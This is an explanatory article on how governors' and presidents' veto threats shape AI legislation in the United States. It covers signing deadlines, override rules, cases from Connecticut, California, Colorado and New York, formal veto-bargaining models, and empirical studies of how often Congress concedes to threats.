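# How veto threats reshape AI bills in the United States

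## Vetoes, overrides and signing deadlines

A governor or the president can veto, or reject, a bill the legislature has passed. Legislators can override the veto by passing the bill again, usually with two thirds of the votes in each chamber, but they seldom succeed. Sponsors therefore have good reason to find out early what the governor or president will accept and to write the bill accordingly.

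In May 2025, the sponsor of Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, a wide-ranging bill on artificial intelligence, removed its sections on algorithmic discrimination a few hours before the Senate voted. Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful unequal treatment caused by an automated system's decisions. The sections required companies that build or use AI for decisions about jobs, housing or loans to assess the impact of their systems and take other steps against such discrimination. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had threatened to veto a similar bill the year before, and it had died in the state House. The sponsor, Senator James Maroney, also a Democrat, said he hoped to avoid a veto, the news site CT Mirror (2025) reported. He also wanted Republican votes, according to Pluribus News in *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*, so the governor was not the only reason for the cuts. The Senate passed the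 revised bill by 32 votes to 4, but Lamont still threatened a veto, and the House never voted on it.

### A bill's route to the executive

Congress and every state legislature except Nebraska's have two chambers, and a bill has to pass both in the same form. A legislator introduces the bill in one chamber, and a committee takes it up. A governor's office can intervene at the start by proposing a competing bill, as Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont's did in 2025. While the committee works on the text, the governor's staff can suggest wording to the sponsor or criticize the bill in public. Lamont's chief innovation officer, Daniel O'Keefe, warned that the Senate's plans for AI could have a "chilling effect."

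Governor Jared Polis of Colorado has often headed off bills before they reached his desk, according to KUNC's public radio program *Purplish* (2025). But when he vetoed a bill on social media in 2025, he wrote that its sponsors had rejected his office's suggestions.

The governor's next chance to intervene comes before the full chamber votes. Leaders decide which bills get a vote, so a governor can stop a bill in the House by persuading the speaker alone. CT Mirror (2025) reported in July that Connecticut's speaker, Matt Ritter, had declined to bring up Maroney's AI bills in both 2024 and 2025 after Lamont threatened a veto. A bill that passes the first chamber goes through committee and a floor vote again in the second, where the governor's staff have the same chances to intervene.

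The White House can state the president's position on a bill, sometimes with a veto threat, in a formal document to Congress called a Statement of Administration Policy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, prepares these statements. Under its *Circular No. A-19*, OMB also coordinates what federal agencies recommend to Congress on proposed, pending and passed bills. According to OMB's *Legislative Coordination and Clearance* (2025), the office consults other White House staff on whether a bill needs a statement, drafts one, circulates it to agencies for comment and sends the cleared version to Congress.

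The White House times the release of a Statement of Administration Policy for maximum influence, when the House Rules Committee or one of the chambers takes up the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statements of Administration Policy* (2016). A statement that the president intends to veto the bill signals firm opposition. If the threat is only that senior advisers would recommend a veto, the president may be more willing to negotiate, according to the agency's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations*.

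Once both chambers have passed a bill, clerks prepare the official copy. *Enactment of Statutes and Adoption of Resolutions* (Micheli, 2020) describes this process in California, where the state printer prints the copy, a clerk checks it against the original and legislative officers sign it. The bill then goes to the governor, whose time to decide runs from that delivery, not from the final vote.

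A bill that New York's legislature passes in June may not reach the governor until December. The governor's staff use those months to consult supporters and opponents, according to *The Bill Passed*, a guide by Reinvent Albany, which campaigns for open government. The staff can also ask for a chapter amendment, a second bill that the legislature agrees to pass in return for the governor's signature on the first.

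Agencies advise the governor again when a bill reaches the governor's desk. California's legislature can usually still take the bill back at this point. Capitol Weekly describes how the Assembly's chief clerk retrieved AB 60 after the bill's author asked for its return and the Assembly agreed unanimously.

An executive who vetoes a bill normally returns it with written objections. Colorado's Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the words "disapproved and vetoed" are not a valid veto, because the state constitution requires the governor to give reasons. Those reasons can guide the next draft. New York State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal said that "we seem to be negotiating through veto messages" as he prepared to try for a third time to pass a bill that Governor Kathy Hochul had vetoed, according to City & State's *Democrats in the NY Legislature have supermajorities. They aren't using them* (2024).

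### How long the executive has, and what silence means

The state deadlines and override thresholds below come from Article IV of the California, New York, Connecticut and Colorado constitutions. Those for Congress come from the Congressional Research Service.

| | Time to act | If the executive does nothing | Votes to override | Who controls delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 12 days. For bills on the desk when the session ends: until September 30 in even-numbered years, and 30 days after the recess begins in odd-numbered years | The bill becomes law | Two thirds of the members of each chamber | Legislative clerks, after printing and signatures |
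| New York | 10 days, not counting Sundays; 30 days after final adjournment | The bill becomes law during the session and dies after final adjournment | Two thirds of the members elected to each chamber | Formally the chamber that passed the bill first; in practice the governor |
| Connecticut | 5 days, not counting Sundays and legal holidays; 15 days from delivery once the legislature has adjourned | The bill becomes law | Two thirds of the members of each chamber | The legislature, within 25 days of passage for bills that staff have not finished preparing at adjournment |
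| Colorado | 10 days; 30 days after adjournment | The bill becomes law | Two thirds of the members elected to each chamber | Legislative leaders |
| Congress | 10 days, not counting Sundays | The bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and the president cannot return it | Two thirds of each chamber | Congress |

In California, Connecticut and Colorado, a governor who opposes a bill has to veto it, because it becomes law if the governor takes no action. Washington State has the same rule, and its governor has five days to act during the session and 20 afterwards, according to LegiScan's *Governor Deadlines & Effective Dates*, a simplified table from a bill-tracking service. The president can block a bill by not signing it if Congress has adjourned. Congress cannot override this pocket veto, so supporters have to reintroduce the bill and pass it again.

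Reinvent Albany writes that New York's legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s, but that in practice the governor can let a bill die by inaction if it arrives after about December 22. The group doubts that this is constitutional but found no record of the legislature challenging it in court.

NYPIRG's *Governor Hochul Vetoes Lobbying Reform* (2023) explains that in New York, the chamber that passed a bill first controls when it goes to the governor, and could in theory overwhelm the governor's staff by sending hundreds of bills at once. But the legislature and the governor long ago agreed informally that the governor would call bills up in small batches. Contentious bills usually come last, which gives the governor's office more time to decide and to bargain.

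California's legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on August 31, 2026, the last day of the session, and Governor Gavin Newsom had 30 days to sign or veto them, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom signed several child safety bills on September 10 but waited until the final day to act on SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers.

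Timing also determines whether a legislature can override a veto. Colorado's legislature cannot do so once it has adjourned, so leaders who send the governor a bill in the last days of the session give up that option. In Connecticut, the Secretary of the State calls legislators back for a special session of up to three days solely to reconsider vetoed bills, most recently on June 15, 2026, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Journal of the House* (2026). California's constitution bars most votes on bills after August in an even-numbered year but exempts vetoed bills.

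### Why overrides are rare where one party governs

According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, 37 states require two thirds of each chamber to override a veto, seven require three fifths and six require a simple majority. Overrides can be routine when the governor's opposing party controls the legislature. Republicans in Kentucky, who need only a simple majority, have overridden almost every veto by their Democratic governor.

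Vetoes usually work differently in a trifecta, where one party controls both chambers and the governorship. California, Colorado and New York are all Democratic trifectas with some of the highest veto rates in the country. MultiState found that nine states overrode a veto in the 2025–2026 sessions, and none of these three was among them.

Vetoed bills have often passed with enough votes to override the veto. Colorado's 2025 social media bill passed the Senate by 29 to 6 and the House by 46 to 18, in both cases more than the two thirds needed to override. After Governor Polis vetoed it, the Senate voted 29 to 6 to override. The House then voted 51 to 13 to postpone its vote until May 9, two days after the session was due to end. About 30 representatives who had voted for the bill supported the delay, which spared them from voting to uphold the veto of a bill they had backed (The Colorado Sun,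 2025).

New York has a similar history. In 2018 its Republican-led Senate voted unanimously to override Governor Andrew Cuomo's veto of a bill on full-day kindergarten. The Democratic Assembly had also passed the bill unanimously, but Speaker Carl Heastie declined to follow the Senate. The political scientist Gerald Benjamin describes this case in Gotham Gazette's *New York and the Veto–Proof Legislature*, written after Democrats won two thirds of the seats in both chambers in the 2020 election. At that time, the chambers had not jointly overridden a veto since 2006.

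Legislators who vote to override a governor of their own party publicly defy their party's leader, who also controls the agencies their constituents depend on. The Democratic consultant Hank Sheinkopf asked in City & State, "Why would you want to make the governor angry unless absolutely necessary?" Heastie called overrides "nuclear options." Another consultant, Jake Dilemani, doubted that Hochul would retaliate, so legislators may be holding back partly out of habit or caution.

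Congress also rarely overrides vetoes. It overrode only six presidential vetoes between 2001 and the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Day of Rare Defiance Looms for Congress, if Willing, on Thursday*. In January 2026 the House let two of President Donald Trump's vetoes stand, although both bills had passed without opposition. Republicans preferred to avoid a fight with the president in an election year, Newsday reported.

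Legislators sometimes override a governor of their own party, mostly over money. Benjamin cites Republican legislatures in Mississippi and Oklahoma that did so on budget bills, and Colorado's last two overrides, in 2007 and 2011, also concerned spending. These overrides are weak precedents for a bill that regulates technology companies.

Even a lopsided vote for an AI bill gives it little protection. In November 2026 Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI platforms warn users that the information they receive may be inaccurate. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

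### Threats, expectations and changes to the text

A veto threat is a statement, by the executive or someone speaking with authority, that the executive will veto a bill unless it changes. Lamont's warning that kept Senate Bill 2 off the House floor in 2025 was a veto threat. An anticipated veto is one that legislators expect and draft around, whether or not anyone has threatened it. Maroney's cuts before the Senate vote were a response to an anticipated veto. Lamont had said that day only that he was "really cautious about the bill," but Maroney remembered what had happened in 2024. An anticipated veto is harder to document because the only evidence may be a missing clause, which the sponsor may have removed for other reasons.

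Dilution is a change that weakens a bill's requirements, narrows its coverage or reduces its penalties. Pluribus News reports in *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill* that the Connecticut governor's office asked Maroney in 2026 to drop a requirement that employers give workers a "high-level statement" of the reasons for an adverse decision, and that the clause was removed.

Redirection moves a bill's subject into a working group, an executive order, an agency rule or a narrower bill that the executive favors. Lamont tried this in 2025 with a competing bill that would have confirmed that existing anti-discrimination law covers AI and created a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets companies test their systems without fear of enforcement. Redirection can also accompany cuts to the original bill. Connecticut's 2026 bill lost the clause on employers' reasons and gained Lamont's sandbox.

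### What AI bills usually contain

Negotiations over AI bills tend to return to the same provisions. In a safety plan, a developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. An incident report is a notice that a company must send to the authorities when its system causes or nearly causes serious harm. In a third-party audit, an outside examiner checks a company's systems or its compliance. California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed in 2026, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. An impact assessment is usually a company's own study of how a system could harm the people it affects. Connecticut's 2026 law requires employers to make disclosures but not to conduct this kind of risk assessment (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto 2026).

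A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, so a court can judge conduct that no specific rule covers. Whistleblower protection bars companies from punishing employees who report dangers. Connecticut's version covers people who work on frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and report catastrophic risks. Companies pay fines to the state for violations, often up to a maximum set in the bill. A private right to sue lets injured people sue a company themselves, without waiting for the state to act. California's SB 1119 gives that right to children who suffer actual harm and to their parents, while the other California bills that WilmerHale reviewed leave enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general.

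## How the prospect of a veto changes a bill

Political scientists use bargaining models to study how veto power changes bills, even those the executive signs. Most of these models place every possible version of a bill on a single line. Suppose the line measures how strict an AI law is, from 0 to 100. At 0 the state has no AI law. This is the status quo, which remains if no bill becomes law. A bill near 100 might require independent audits, set heavy fines and let injured people sue. The legislature's ideal law is at 80. The legislature and the governor each judge a law by its distance from their own ideal, so a law 10 points too strict is as bad as one 10 points too weak.

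### When the legislature knows what the governor will sign

A governor whose ideal is 30 would rather have a law at 50 than no law, because 50 is 20 points from the ideal and 0 is 30 points from it. A law at 60 is as far from the ideal as no law, so the governor accepts any bill up to 60 (the models usually assume that the executive signs in a tie) and vetoes anything stricter. The legislature can predict this, so it passes a bill at 60 and the governor signs it. In this simplest form of the anticipated veto, the bill is 20 points weaker than the legislature wanted, although nobody has vetoed or threatened anything.

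The reasoning comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which is about school budgets. In some states, officials propose a budget and voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. Officials who want to spend as much as possible can ask for more than the typical voter wants, as long as most voters still prefer the proposal to the fallback. Later political scientists applied this reasoning to vetoes, with the legislature proposing a bill and the executive approving or rejecting it.

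The governor in the example gains nothing from the bill, since a law at 60 is no better than no law. The legislature gets all the benefit because it writes the text and the governor can only sign or veto it. Cameron and Gibson (2020) call this a "huge, constitutionally entrenched power advantage" for Congress over the president in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*. Governors whose staff suggest wording while a bill is still in committee probably do better than the model predicts.

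If the governor's ideal is 40 or higher, the veto doesn't change the bill, because the governor would accept the 80 that the legislature wants. A governor who wants no law at all would veto everything. Between 0 and 40, each one-point drop in the governor's ideal lowers the bill by two points. No vetoes occur if everyone knows what everyone else wants. In *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, Cameron and McCarty (2004) conclude that counting vetoes can't show how much power the veto gives an executive.

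The possibility of an override can make the bill stricter. The override pivot is the legislator whose vote decides whether the override reaches two thirds. If the pivot's ideal is 35, the pivot prefers any bill up to 70 to no law. The legislature can then pass a bill at 70 even if the governor objects. Cameron and McCarty assume that the executive signs such a bill, because losing an override vote would hurt the executive at least slightly.

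Defying a governor of their own party also hurts legislators, which the basic model ignores. Suppose the pivot thinks defiance is as bad as moving the law 15 points further from the pivot's ideal. A bill at 55 is 20 points stricter than that ideal, and adding 15 for defiance brings the total to 35, which is as bad for the pivot as having no law. The pivot will not vote to override a veto of anything stricter than 55. The legislature does better by passing a bill at 60, which the governor will sign. In this example, the override stops mattering once defiance is as bad as 10 points or more, even if two thirds of legislators would like a stricter law than the governor would.

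### When the governor's ideal is uncertain

Vetoes occur in these models when the legislature misjudges what the governor will accept. Suppose legislators know only that the governor's ideal is 70, 45 or 20. A governor at 70 or 45 would sign a bill at 80, but a governor at 20 would sign nothing stricter than 40. The legislature can pass a bill at 40, which is sure to be signed but is 40 points from its ideal. Or it can pass its ideal bill, at 80, and risk a veto that leaves no law, which is 80 points away. The risk is worth taking if the chance that the governor is at 20 is below 50%.

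Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, added a step in which the executive speaks before the legislature proposes a bill. The statement costs nothing and commits the executive to nothing. In the example, it can still change the bill:

| Governor's ideal | Strictest bill the governor would sign | What the governor says | Bill the legislature passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | Signals assent | 80 |
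| 45 | 90 | Threatens a veto | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | Threatens a veto | 40 |

None of the three governors would gain by saying something else. The governor at 70 is 10 points from a law at 80 and 30 points from a law at 40, so a threat would backfire. The governor at 45 is 35 points from a law at 80 but only 5 points from a law at 40, so that governor threatens a veto. The threat is a bluff, because a law at 80 would still be better for that governor than no law. The governor at 20 makes the same threat and means it, so legislators can't tell whether a threat is a bluff.

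The legislature will give way only if the threat is likely enough to be sincere. If it ignores the threat and passes 80, a governor at 45 signs and a governor at 20 vetoes. Conceding 40 points for certain is better than that gamble if a governor who has made a threat is at least as likely to be at 20 as at 45. If the governor is more likely to be bluffing, the legislature should pass 80 anyway.

Suppose the governor's position is 70 with a probability of 40%, 45 with a probability of 25%, and 20 with a probability of 35%. If the governor makes no statement, the legislature takes a risk and passes a bill at 80, which is vetoed 35% of the time, and the outcome is on average 28 points from the legislature's ideal. If the legislature heeds threats, it passes a bill at 40 in 60% of cases, never faces a veto, and ends up on average 24 points from its ideal. The legislature therefore does better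 by heeding threats, even though it sometimes yields to a bluff.

More detailed threats would not help. If legislators believed a governor who named an exact ideal, they would pass a bill at 80 for a governor at 45 and a bill at 40 for a governor at 20. The governor at 45 would then claim to be at 20, because 40 is closer to 45 than 80 is. Matthews proved that, however many kinds of executive there are, talk can lead to at most two bills: the one the legislature likes best and one compromise.

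In *Veto Threats*, Matthews calls it ironic that executives veto only the compromise. A governor who wants no AI law at all would also threaten a veto, receive the compromise bill at 40, and veto it. The legislature passes the bill at 80 only when the governor has signaled assent, so that version isn't vetoed. A veto that follows a concession is therefore weak evidence that a slightly larger concession would have worked.

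Legislators can learn from a threat only if some governors would rather not make one. If the governor at 70 were at 55 instead, she would be 15 points from a law at 40 and 25 points from a law at 80. All three governors would then prefer the compromise and threaten a veto, so legislators would learn nothing. Even when threats could be informative, the model always has another equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behavior alone) where governors make threats at random and legislators ignore them. The model can't predict which of the two equilibria will occur.

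An executive who says nothing also influences the bill. Cameron writes in *The Presidential Veto* that "silence implies consent." By the same logic, a governor who wants a strict law may have to say so. If legislators think the governor is probably at 20 and hear nothing to change their minds, they will pass a bill at 40 to avoid a veto.

### When breaking a threat is costly

In Matthews's model, a governor who threatens a veto and then signs the bill loses nothing. Daniel Ingberman and Dennis Yao published a different model in 1991. As Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann describe it in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (2000), everyone knows the executive's ideal policy. The executive publicly announces which bills are acceptable, pledges to veto all others, and suffers a penalty for breaking that pledge.

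Without a pledge, the governor at 30 in the earlier example would sign anything up to 60. Suppose the governor pledges to veto anything above 50, and breaking the pledge is as bad for the governor as 10 points of policy. A bill at 51 would be 21 points too strict, and signing it would add the 10-point penalty, for a total of 31. Having no law is only 30 points from what the governor wants, so the governor would keep the pledge. The legislature therefore passes a bill at 50. If the penalty were 30 points, the governor could pledge to veto anything above 30 and get exactly the law the governor wants.

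The governor can also pledge too much. If the penalty is 10 points and the governor pledges to veto any bill above 30, the legislature still passes a bill at 50. The governor signs it, incurs the penalty and ends up no better off than with no law.

A veto threat works best when it draws a clear line. Cameron and colleagues give "no new taxes" as an example of a pledge that an executive either keeps or breaks. If the penalty for breaking a pledge instead grows with the size of the breach, the legislature can push the bill slightly past the line and the governor will still sign it. In the example, this takes away everything the governor gained from the pledge.

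A pledge is also useless against a legislature that can override a veto. If the pivot accepts 70 and doesn't mind defying the governor, the legislature passes 70 regardless of the governor's pledge. If the pivot accepts only 50, the governor can use a pledge to bring the bill down from 60 to 50, but no further.

In Matthews's model, a veto threat gives legislators information about what the governor already wants, whereas in Ingberman and Yao's it changes what the governor is willing to sign. A private warning from the governor's staff to a sponsor could work as Matthews describes, but is unlikely to work as Ingberman and Yao describe, because the public would never know that the governor had backed down. Cameron and colleagues found that Matthews's model fits the record of bills in Congress better.

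### When the legislature can try again

After a veto, the legislature can revise the bill and send it back to the same executive, which is called sequential veto bargaining. According to Cameron and McCarty, the political scientist David Primo proved in 2002 that these extra rounds change nothing if everyone knows the governor's ideal policy. A governor whose ideal is 30 and who vetoes a bill at 60 can expect only another bill at 60, and so gains nothing by waiting.

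Uncertainty gives the governor a reason to hold out. Suppose the legislature first passes a bill at 80 and would offer one at 40 after a veto. A governor at 20 vetoes the first bill and signs the second. A governor at 45 has a harder choice. Signing the first bill produces a law 35 points stricter than the governor wants. A veto might lead to a law only 5 points off, but it might also lead to no law, which is 45 points off, because the sponsor could lose an election or leaders could give the floor time to something else.

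If the risk of getting no second bill is 75%, a veto leaves the governor 35 points off on average, the same as signing. At any lower risk, a governor who expects any second bill to be at 40 prefers to veto. Political scientists call it a strategic veto when an executive rejects a bill that is better than no law in order to get a better one.

The legislature can be a little bolder too. With only one attempt, it should start at 80 if the chance that the governor is at 20 is below 50%. With a possible second attempt, and a 75% risk that the second bill never comes, that threshold rises to about 57%.

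Important bills have powerful supporters who will bring them back, so an executive risks less by vetoing them. Cameron and McCarty therefore expect executives to veto important bills more often than minor ones, and legislatures to concede less when passing those bills again. They also expect fewer vetoes of important bills at the end of a session, when a veto can no longer produce a better offer.

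The second bill can sometimes be stronger than the first. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that a legislature can sometimes "leapfrog" by starting with a weak bill. Suppose the governor's preferred bill is at either 30 or 45 on a scale of bill strength, and the legislature first passes a bill at about 10. A governor at 30 signs it, expecting any later bill to be at 80. A governor at 45 is as far from 10 as from 80, so the legislature can set the first bill just low enough for that governor to veto it and wait. Legislators infer from the veto that the governor is at 45, and they pass a bill at 80.

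With patient players, this beats passing a bill at 60, which either governor would sign, if there is more than about a 71% chance that the governor is at 45. But bargaining in the model ends once the executive signs a bill. A real legislature can return to AI the following year, so a governor at 30 has less reason to believe that a weak law will settle the matter.

An executive may also veto one bill to influence another. *Presidential Reputation and the Veto* (McCarty 1997) models an executive who uses vetoes to build a reputation. Suppose a governor at 45 expects two AI bills on separate subjects, both at 80. If the governor signs both, each law is 35 points too strict, for a total of 70. If the governor vetoes the first and legislators conclude that the governor is at 20, they pass the second at 40. Policy on the first subject is then 45 points from the governor's position and policy on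 the second is 5 points away, for a total of 50. To get the first bill signed, the legislature would have to weaken it to 60.

In McCarty's model, legislators may accommodate a new executive at first and concede less later, a pattern called a honeymoon. Cameron and McCarty think a honeymoon is unlikely when the legislature and executive want similar policies, as they often do when one party controls both. But some Democratic governors have wanted much weaker AI laws than their Democratic legislatures, so they may have a honeymoon too.

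### When the legislature wants a veto

Legislators sometimes care more about how the executive looks than about passing a law. In the model in *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2000), Congress knows the president's views but voters do not, and Congress wants voters to see the president as extreme. It sometimes passes a bill it knows the president will veto, even though a compromise would leave both sides better off than no law.

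Suppose legislators know that the governor is at 20. Voters think there is an 80% chance that the governor is at 45 and a 20% chance of 20, so they place the governor at 40 on average. The legislature could pass a bill at 40, and the governor would sign it. Instead it passes a bill at 80, which a governor at 45 would sign. The governor vetoes it, and voters learn that the governor is at 20. The legislature has given up 40 points of policy to lower the voters' estimate by 20 points. If signing the compromise would have left that estimate unchanged, provoking the veto makes sense only for legislators who value each point of that drop at two or more points of policy.

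The governor also has to care enough about policy to veto the bill, since signing it would protect the governor's image. Cameron and McCarty expect more of these blame-game vetoes in election years and when voters believe the executive largely agrees with them. Voters who already know that the governor is at 20 learn nothing from a veto.

Cameron and Gibson's example is the family leave bill that a Democratic Congress sent to President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, shortly before the 1992 election. Bush had publicly opposed it, and Democrats didn't have the votes to override a veto. They campaigned on his veto, won the presidency and enacted family leave in 1993.

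An outsider can rarely prove that legislators wanted a veto. Cameron lists some signs: a prominent bill, divided government, a coming presidential election and a party-line vote too narrow for an override. Gilmour, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, looks at what people expected when the bill passed. If they were already sure of a veto, uncertainty about the president's views can't explain the veto.

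Legislators have less reason to embarrass a governor of their own party, so the blame game seems unlikely to explain most AI bills in states where one party governs. But they may want to impress activists and donors. Cameron and Gibson call this "virtue signaling" and use it to explain why House Republicans voted 54 times in four years to repeal all or part of the Affordable Care Act, though they had no chance of success. A legislator could send a strict AI bill to a governor of the same party for similar reasons, and the prospect of a veto would then not weaken the bill.

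### What a single line leaves out

Veto models that describe a bill with a single number can't represent a governor who accepts an AI bill's strict testing rules but opposes its right to sue. They also can't represent Connecticut's 2026 trade of a disclosure rule for a regulatory sandbox. Cameron and McCarty think most predictions of the simpler models would still hold if bills varied on more than one dimension, but they are less sure about the models in which an executive sends signals.

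Sponsors can get around a veto by combining a provision the governor dislikes with one the governor values more. Suppose a governor values a requirement for safety plans at 20 points and dislikes a right to sue by 15 points. The governor would sign the first as a separate bill and veto the second, but would sign a bill that contained both because it is worth a net 5 points. Fox and Polborn (2022) show that a line-item veto, which lets the executive strike parts of a bill, can defeat this kind of bundling.

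A legislature can also leave some decisions to the executive. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2019), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, find that a proposer who doesn't know what the other side will accept usually does better by offering a range of options than a single one. In the earlier example, the legislature saw a 40% chance of a governor at 70, a 25% chance of one at 45 and a 35% chance of one at 20. It could pass a bill that lets the governor's agencies set the rules at 40, 49 or 80. The governor at 70 would choose 80, the one at 45 would choose 49 and the one at 20 would choose 40. The legislature would end up about 22 points from its ideal on average, compared with 24 when it relied on veto threats. Leaving details to an agency can therefore produce a stricter law than writing them into the bill.

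The models also treat the legislature as one person with one ideal, although a House speaker alone can block a bill. If the speaker's ideal is 25, the speaker prefers no law to anything above 50 and will not call a vote on such a bill. The legislature passes a bill at 50 even if the governor would sign one at 60. An observer who knows only that the governor threatened a veto may blame the governor for a cut that the speaker would have required anyway.

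The status quo can also change. Romer and Rosenthal found that the worse the fallback is for voters, the more the officials who write the proposal can get. A weak AI law gives the governor a better fallback, so the legislature can get less. If a state already has a law at 20, a governor who prefers 30 will accept nothing stricter than 40. Without that law, the governor would have accepted a bill as strict as 60. A modest first law may therefore make a strict one harder to pass, unless experience with the first law changes what the governor wants.

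Executives can move the status quo themselves. Suppose a governor at 30 can bring policy to 30 by executive order and then vetoes anything stricter. The override pivot at 35, who would have accepted a bill as strict as 70 when there was no law, now accepts nothing stricter than 40. Cameron gives an example from 2008, when Congress voted to ban the CIA from waterboarding, which is widely regarded as torture. President George W. Bush vetoed the ban, the override failed, and the CIA could still use the practice. *Anticipating unilateralism* (Foster 2020) models the possibility that Congress takes such moves into account when it writes a bill. A governor can substitute orders for an AI bill only as far as the governor's existing powers allow.

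Finally, the basic models assume that the executive understands the bill and knows which outcome to prefer. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), neither side knows the executive's preferred outcome at first, and the proposer can produce evidence that helps determine it. An AI bill's sponsor might do this by commissioning a study of what the bill would cost companies.

An executive who can't evaluate a bill may reject even a good one. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study a proposer who chooses among several workable policies and a responder who may not be able to judge the one proposed. The responder worries that the proposer has picked a policy that benefits only the proposer. In one example, the proposer has eight policies and the responder has a one-in-four chance of understanding the proposal. About 84% of the proposals would benefit both sides, but the responder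 approves only 34%. Both sides can gain if the responder is more likely to be well informed, so sponsors of technical bills have a reason to involve the governor's staff early. Ali and colleagues suggest that senators might have been less suspicious of the Treaty of Versailles, which they rejected in 1919, if President Woodrow Wilson had included them in designing it.

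## What studies of veto threats have measured

Political scientists have measured how often Congress changes a bill after a veto threat and how closely state budgets follow governors' requests. Most research on threats covers presidents who faced a Congress controlled by the other party. The governors who shaped recent AI bills mostly faced legislatures controlled by their own party, so the findings may not fully apply to them.

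### How often Congress gives way

Congress sent presidents 2,284 bills between 1945 and 1992, not counting minor ones. Cameron and colleagues studied all 162 that presidents vetoed and a random sample of 281 that they signed. They searched presidential papers, newspapers and a yearly record of Congress for veto threats, then checked whether the final text met the president's objections. At least two people coded each bill independently. They agreed on 96% of threats and 91% of concessions.

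Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of the 443 bills:

| Congress's response | Bills in the sample | Signed | Vetoed | Estimated share of all threatened bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concession | 33 | 0 | 33 | 10% |
| Some concessions | 63 | 27 | 36 | 64% |
| Met every objection | 10 | 10 | 0 | 26% |

The last column applies the weights in the study's appendix, which correct for the overrepresentation of vetoes in the sample. The sample includes every veto but only about 13% of the bills that presidents signed. Presidents vetoed 65% of the threatened bills in the sample, but only about 21% of threatened bills after the correction, so the raw counts make threats look less effective than they were. The corrected figures are fragile, though, because 11 of the 106 bills account for more than half of the total weight.

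Cameron and colleagues estimate that presidents signed 53% of threatened bills after winning partial concessions. Because presidents often settled for less than they had demanded, the researchers doubt that a threat usually works as a binding pledge.

Congress overrode six of the vetoes that followed a refusal to concede, and 12 more override attempts failed by ten votes or fewer. In those cases Congress may have refused to concede because it thought it could override a veto.

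"Some concessions" can mean anything from deleting one phrase to removing most of a bill's provisions. The coding also doesn't show whether Congress would have made the same change anyway, perhaps to win over a few senators. And if legislators weakened a bill because they expected a veto, before the president said anything, the study records no threat and no concession.

### Threatened and unthreatened provisions

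*Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders* (Hassell and Kernell, 2016) tracked 989 riders from 1985 to 2008, some of which had drawn a veto threat. A rider is an unrelated provision or a spending restriction that legislators attach to one of the annual bills that fund the government. The riders that drew no threat served as a comparison group, which helps separate the effect of a threat from changes that would have happened without it.

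One study estimates that Congress had an 18% chance of removing a rider without a veto threat, and that a threat raised the chance to 58%, according to the study's summary on the LSE blog about American politics. Threats had little or no effect in the House. In the Senate, they made a filibuster more likely, which let the minority party hold up the bill. They also made Senate leaders more likely to leave the dispute to negotiators from both chambers.

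The estimate adjusts for some other differences between riders, but presidents don't choose their targets at random. They may threaten riders that already have strong opponents in the Senate, many of which would have failed anyway. They may also threaten the riders Congress wants most, in which case the estimate is too low.

Congress also loses little by dropping a rider, because it still gets its spending bill. But the sponsor of an AI bill may have little left after removing the duty the governor dislikes.

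In *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, Guenther and Kernell (2021) studied all the threatened bills that Congress passed between 1985 and 2016, not just riders. Threats kept out about half of the provisions they targeted. Congress dropped similar provisions much less often when presidents had not threatened them. The House was more likely to pass provisions that the president objected to, and the Senate was more likely to accommodate the president.

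### Bills that never reached the president

All of these studies leave out bills that Congress never passed, so they miss the largest effect a threat can have, which is to kill a bill. They may also overstate how often threats produce a compromise, because a bill is more likely to pass if the two sides can agree. A data set built the same way for the states would omit Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, which died in the House after a veto threat.

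The Congressional Research Service examined the George W. Bush and Obama administrations' Statements of Administration Policy on bills other than spending bills and found 347 veto threats. In 294 of those cases, or 85%, the bill never passed both chambers. Presidents signed the bill in 38 cases and vetoed it in 15.

Most bills fail anyway, so the threats did not necessarily cause those failures. The natural comparison is with bills on which the White House issued a statement without a veto threat. There were 616 such statements, but the Congressional Research Service does not report what happened to the bills. About half of Obama's threats came between 2011 and 2014, when Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. The Senate would probably have stopped many of those bills even without a veto threat.

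The 85% figure has two other weaknesses. A bill that drew two threats counts twice, and a bill counts as a failure even if Congress later enacted its contents as part of another bill.

The wording of a threat was a good predictor of whether the president would veto a bill. When a statement said that the president would veto a bill and Congress passed it anyway, the president vetoed it in 12 of 17 cases. When the statement said only that advisers would recommend a veto, the president did so in 3 of 36. Congress may have changed more of those 36 bills to satisfy the White House, but the analysts did not compare the texts.

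### Vetoes as political theater

Gilmour argues that Congress usually knows when a veto is coming and often wants one. He used news stories from the time each bill passed to study 78 vetoes of significant bills between 1987 and 2000, all from years when the president's opponents controlled Congress.

Reporters or other observers had called the veto certain or nearly certain for 30 of these bills. Another 17 passed under an open threat, with no sign that the president was wavering. Thirteen passed amid real doubt about what the president would do. The remaining 18 were surprises or appeared to have enough votes to override a veto.

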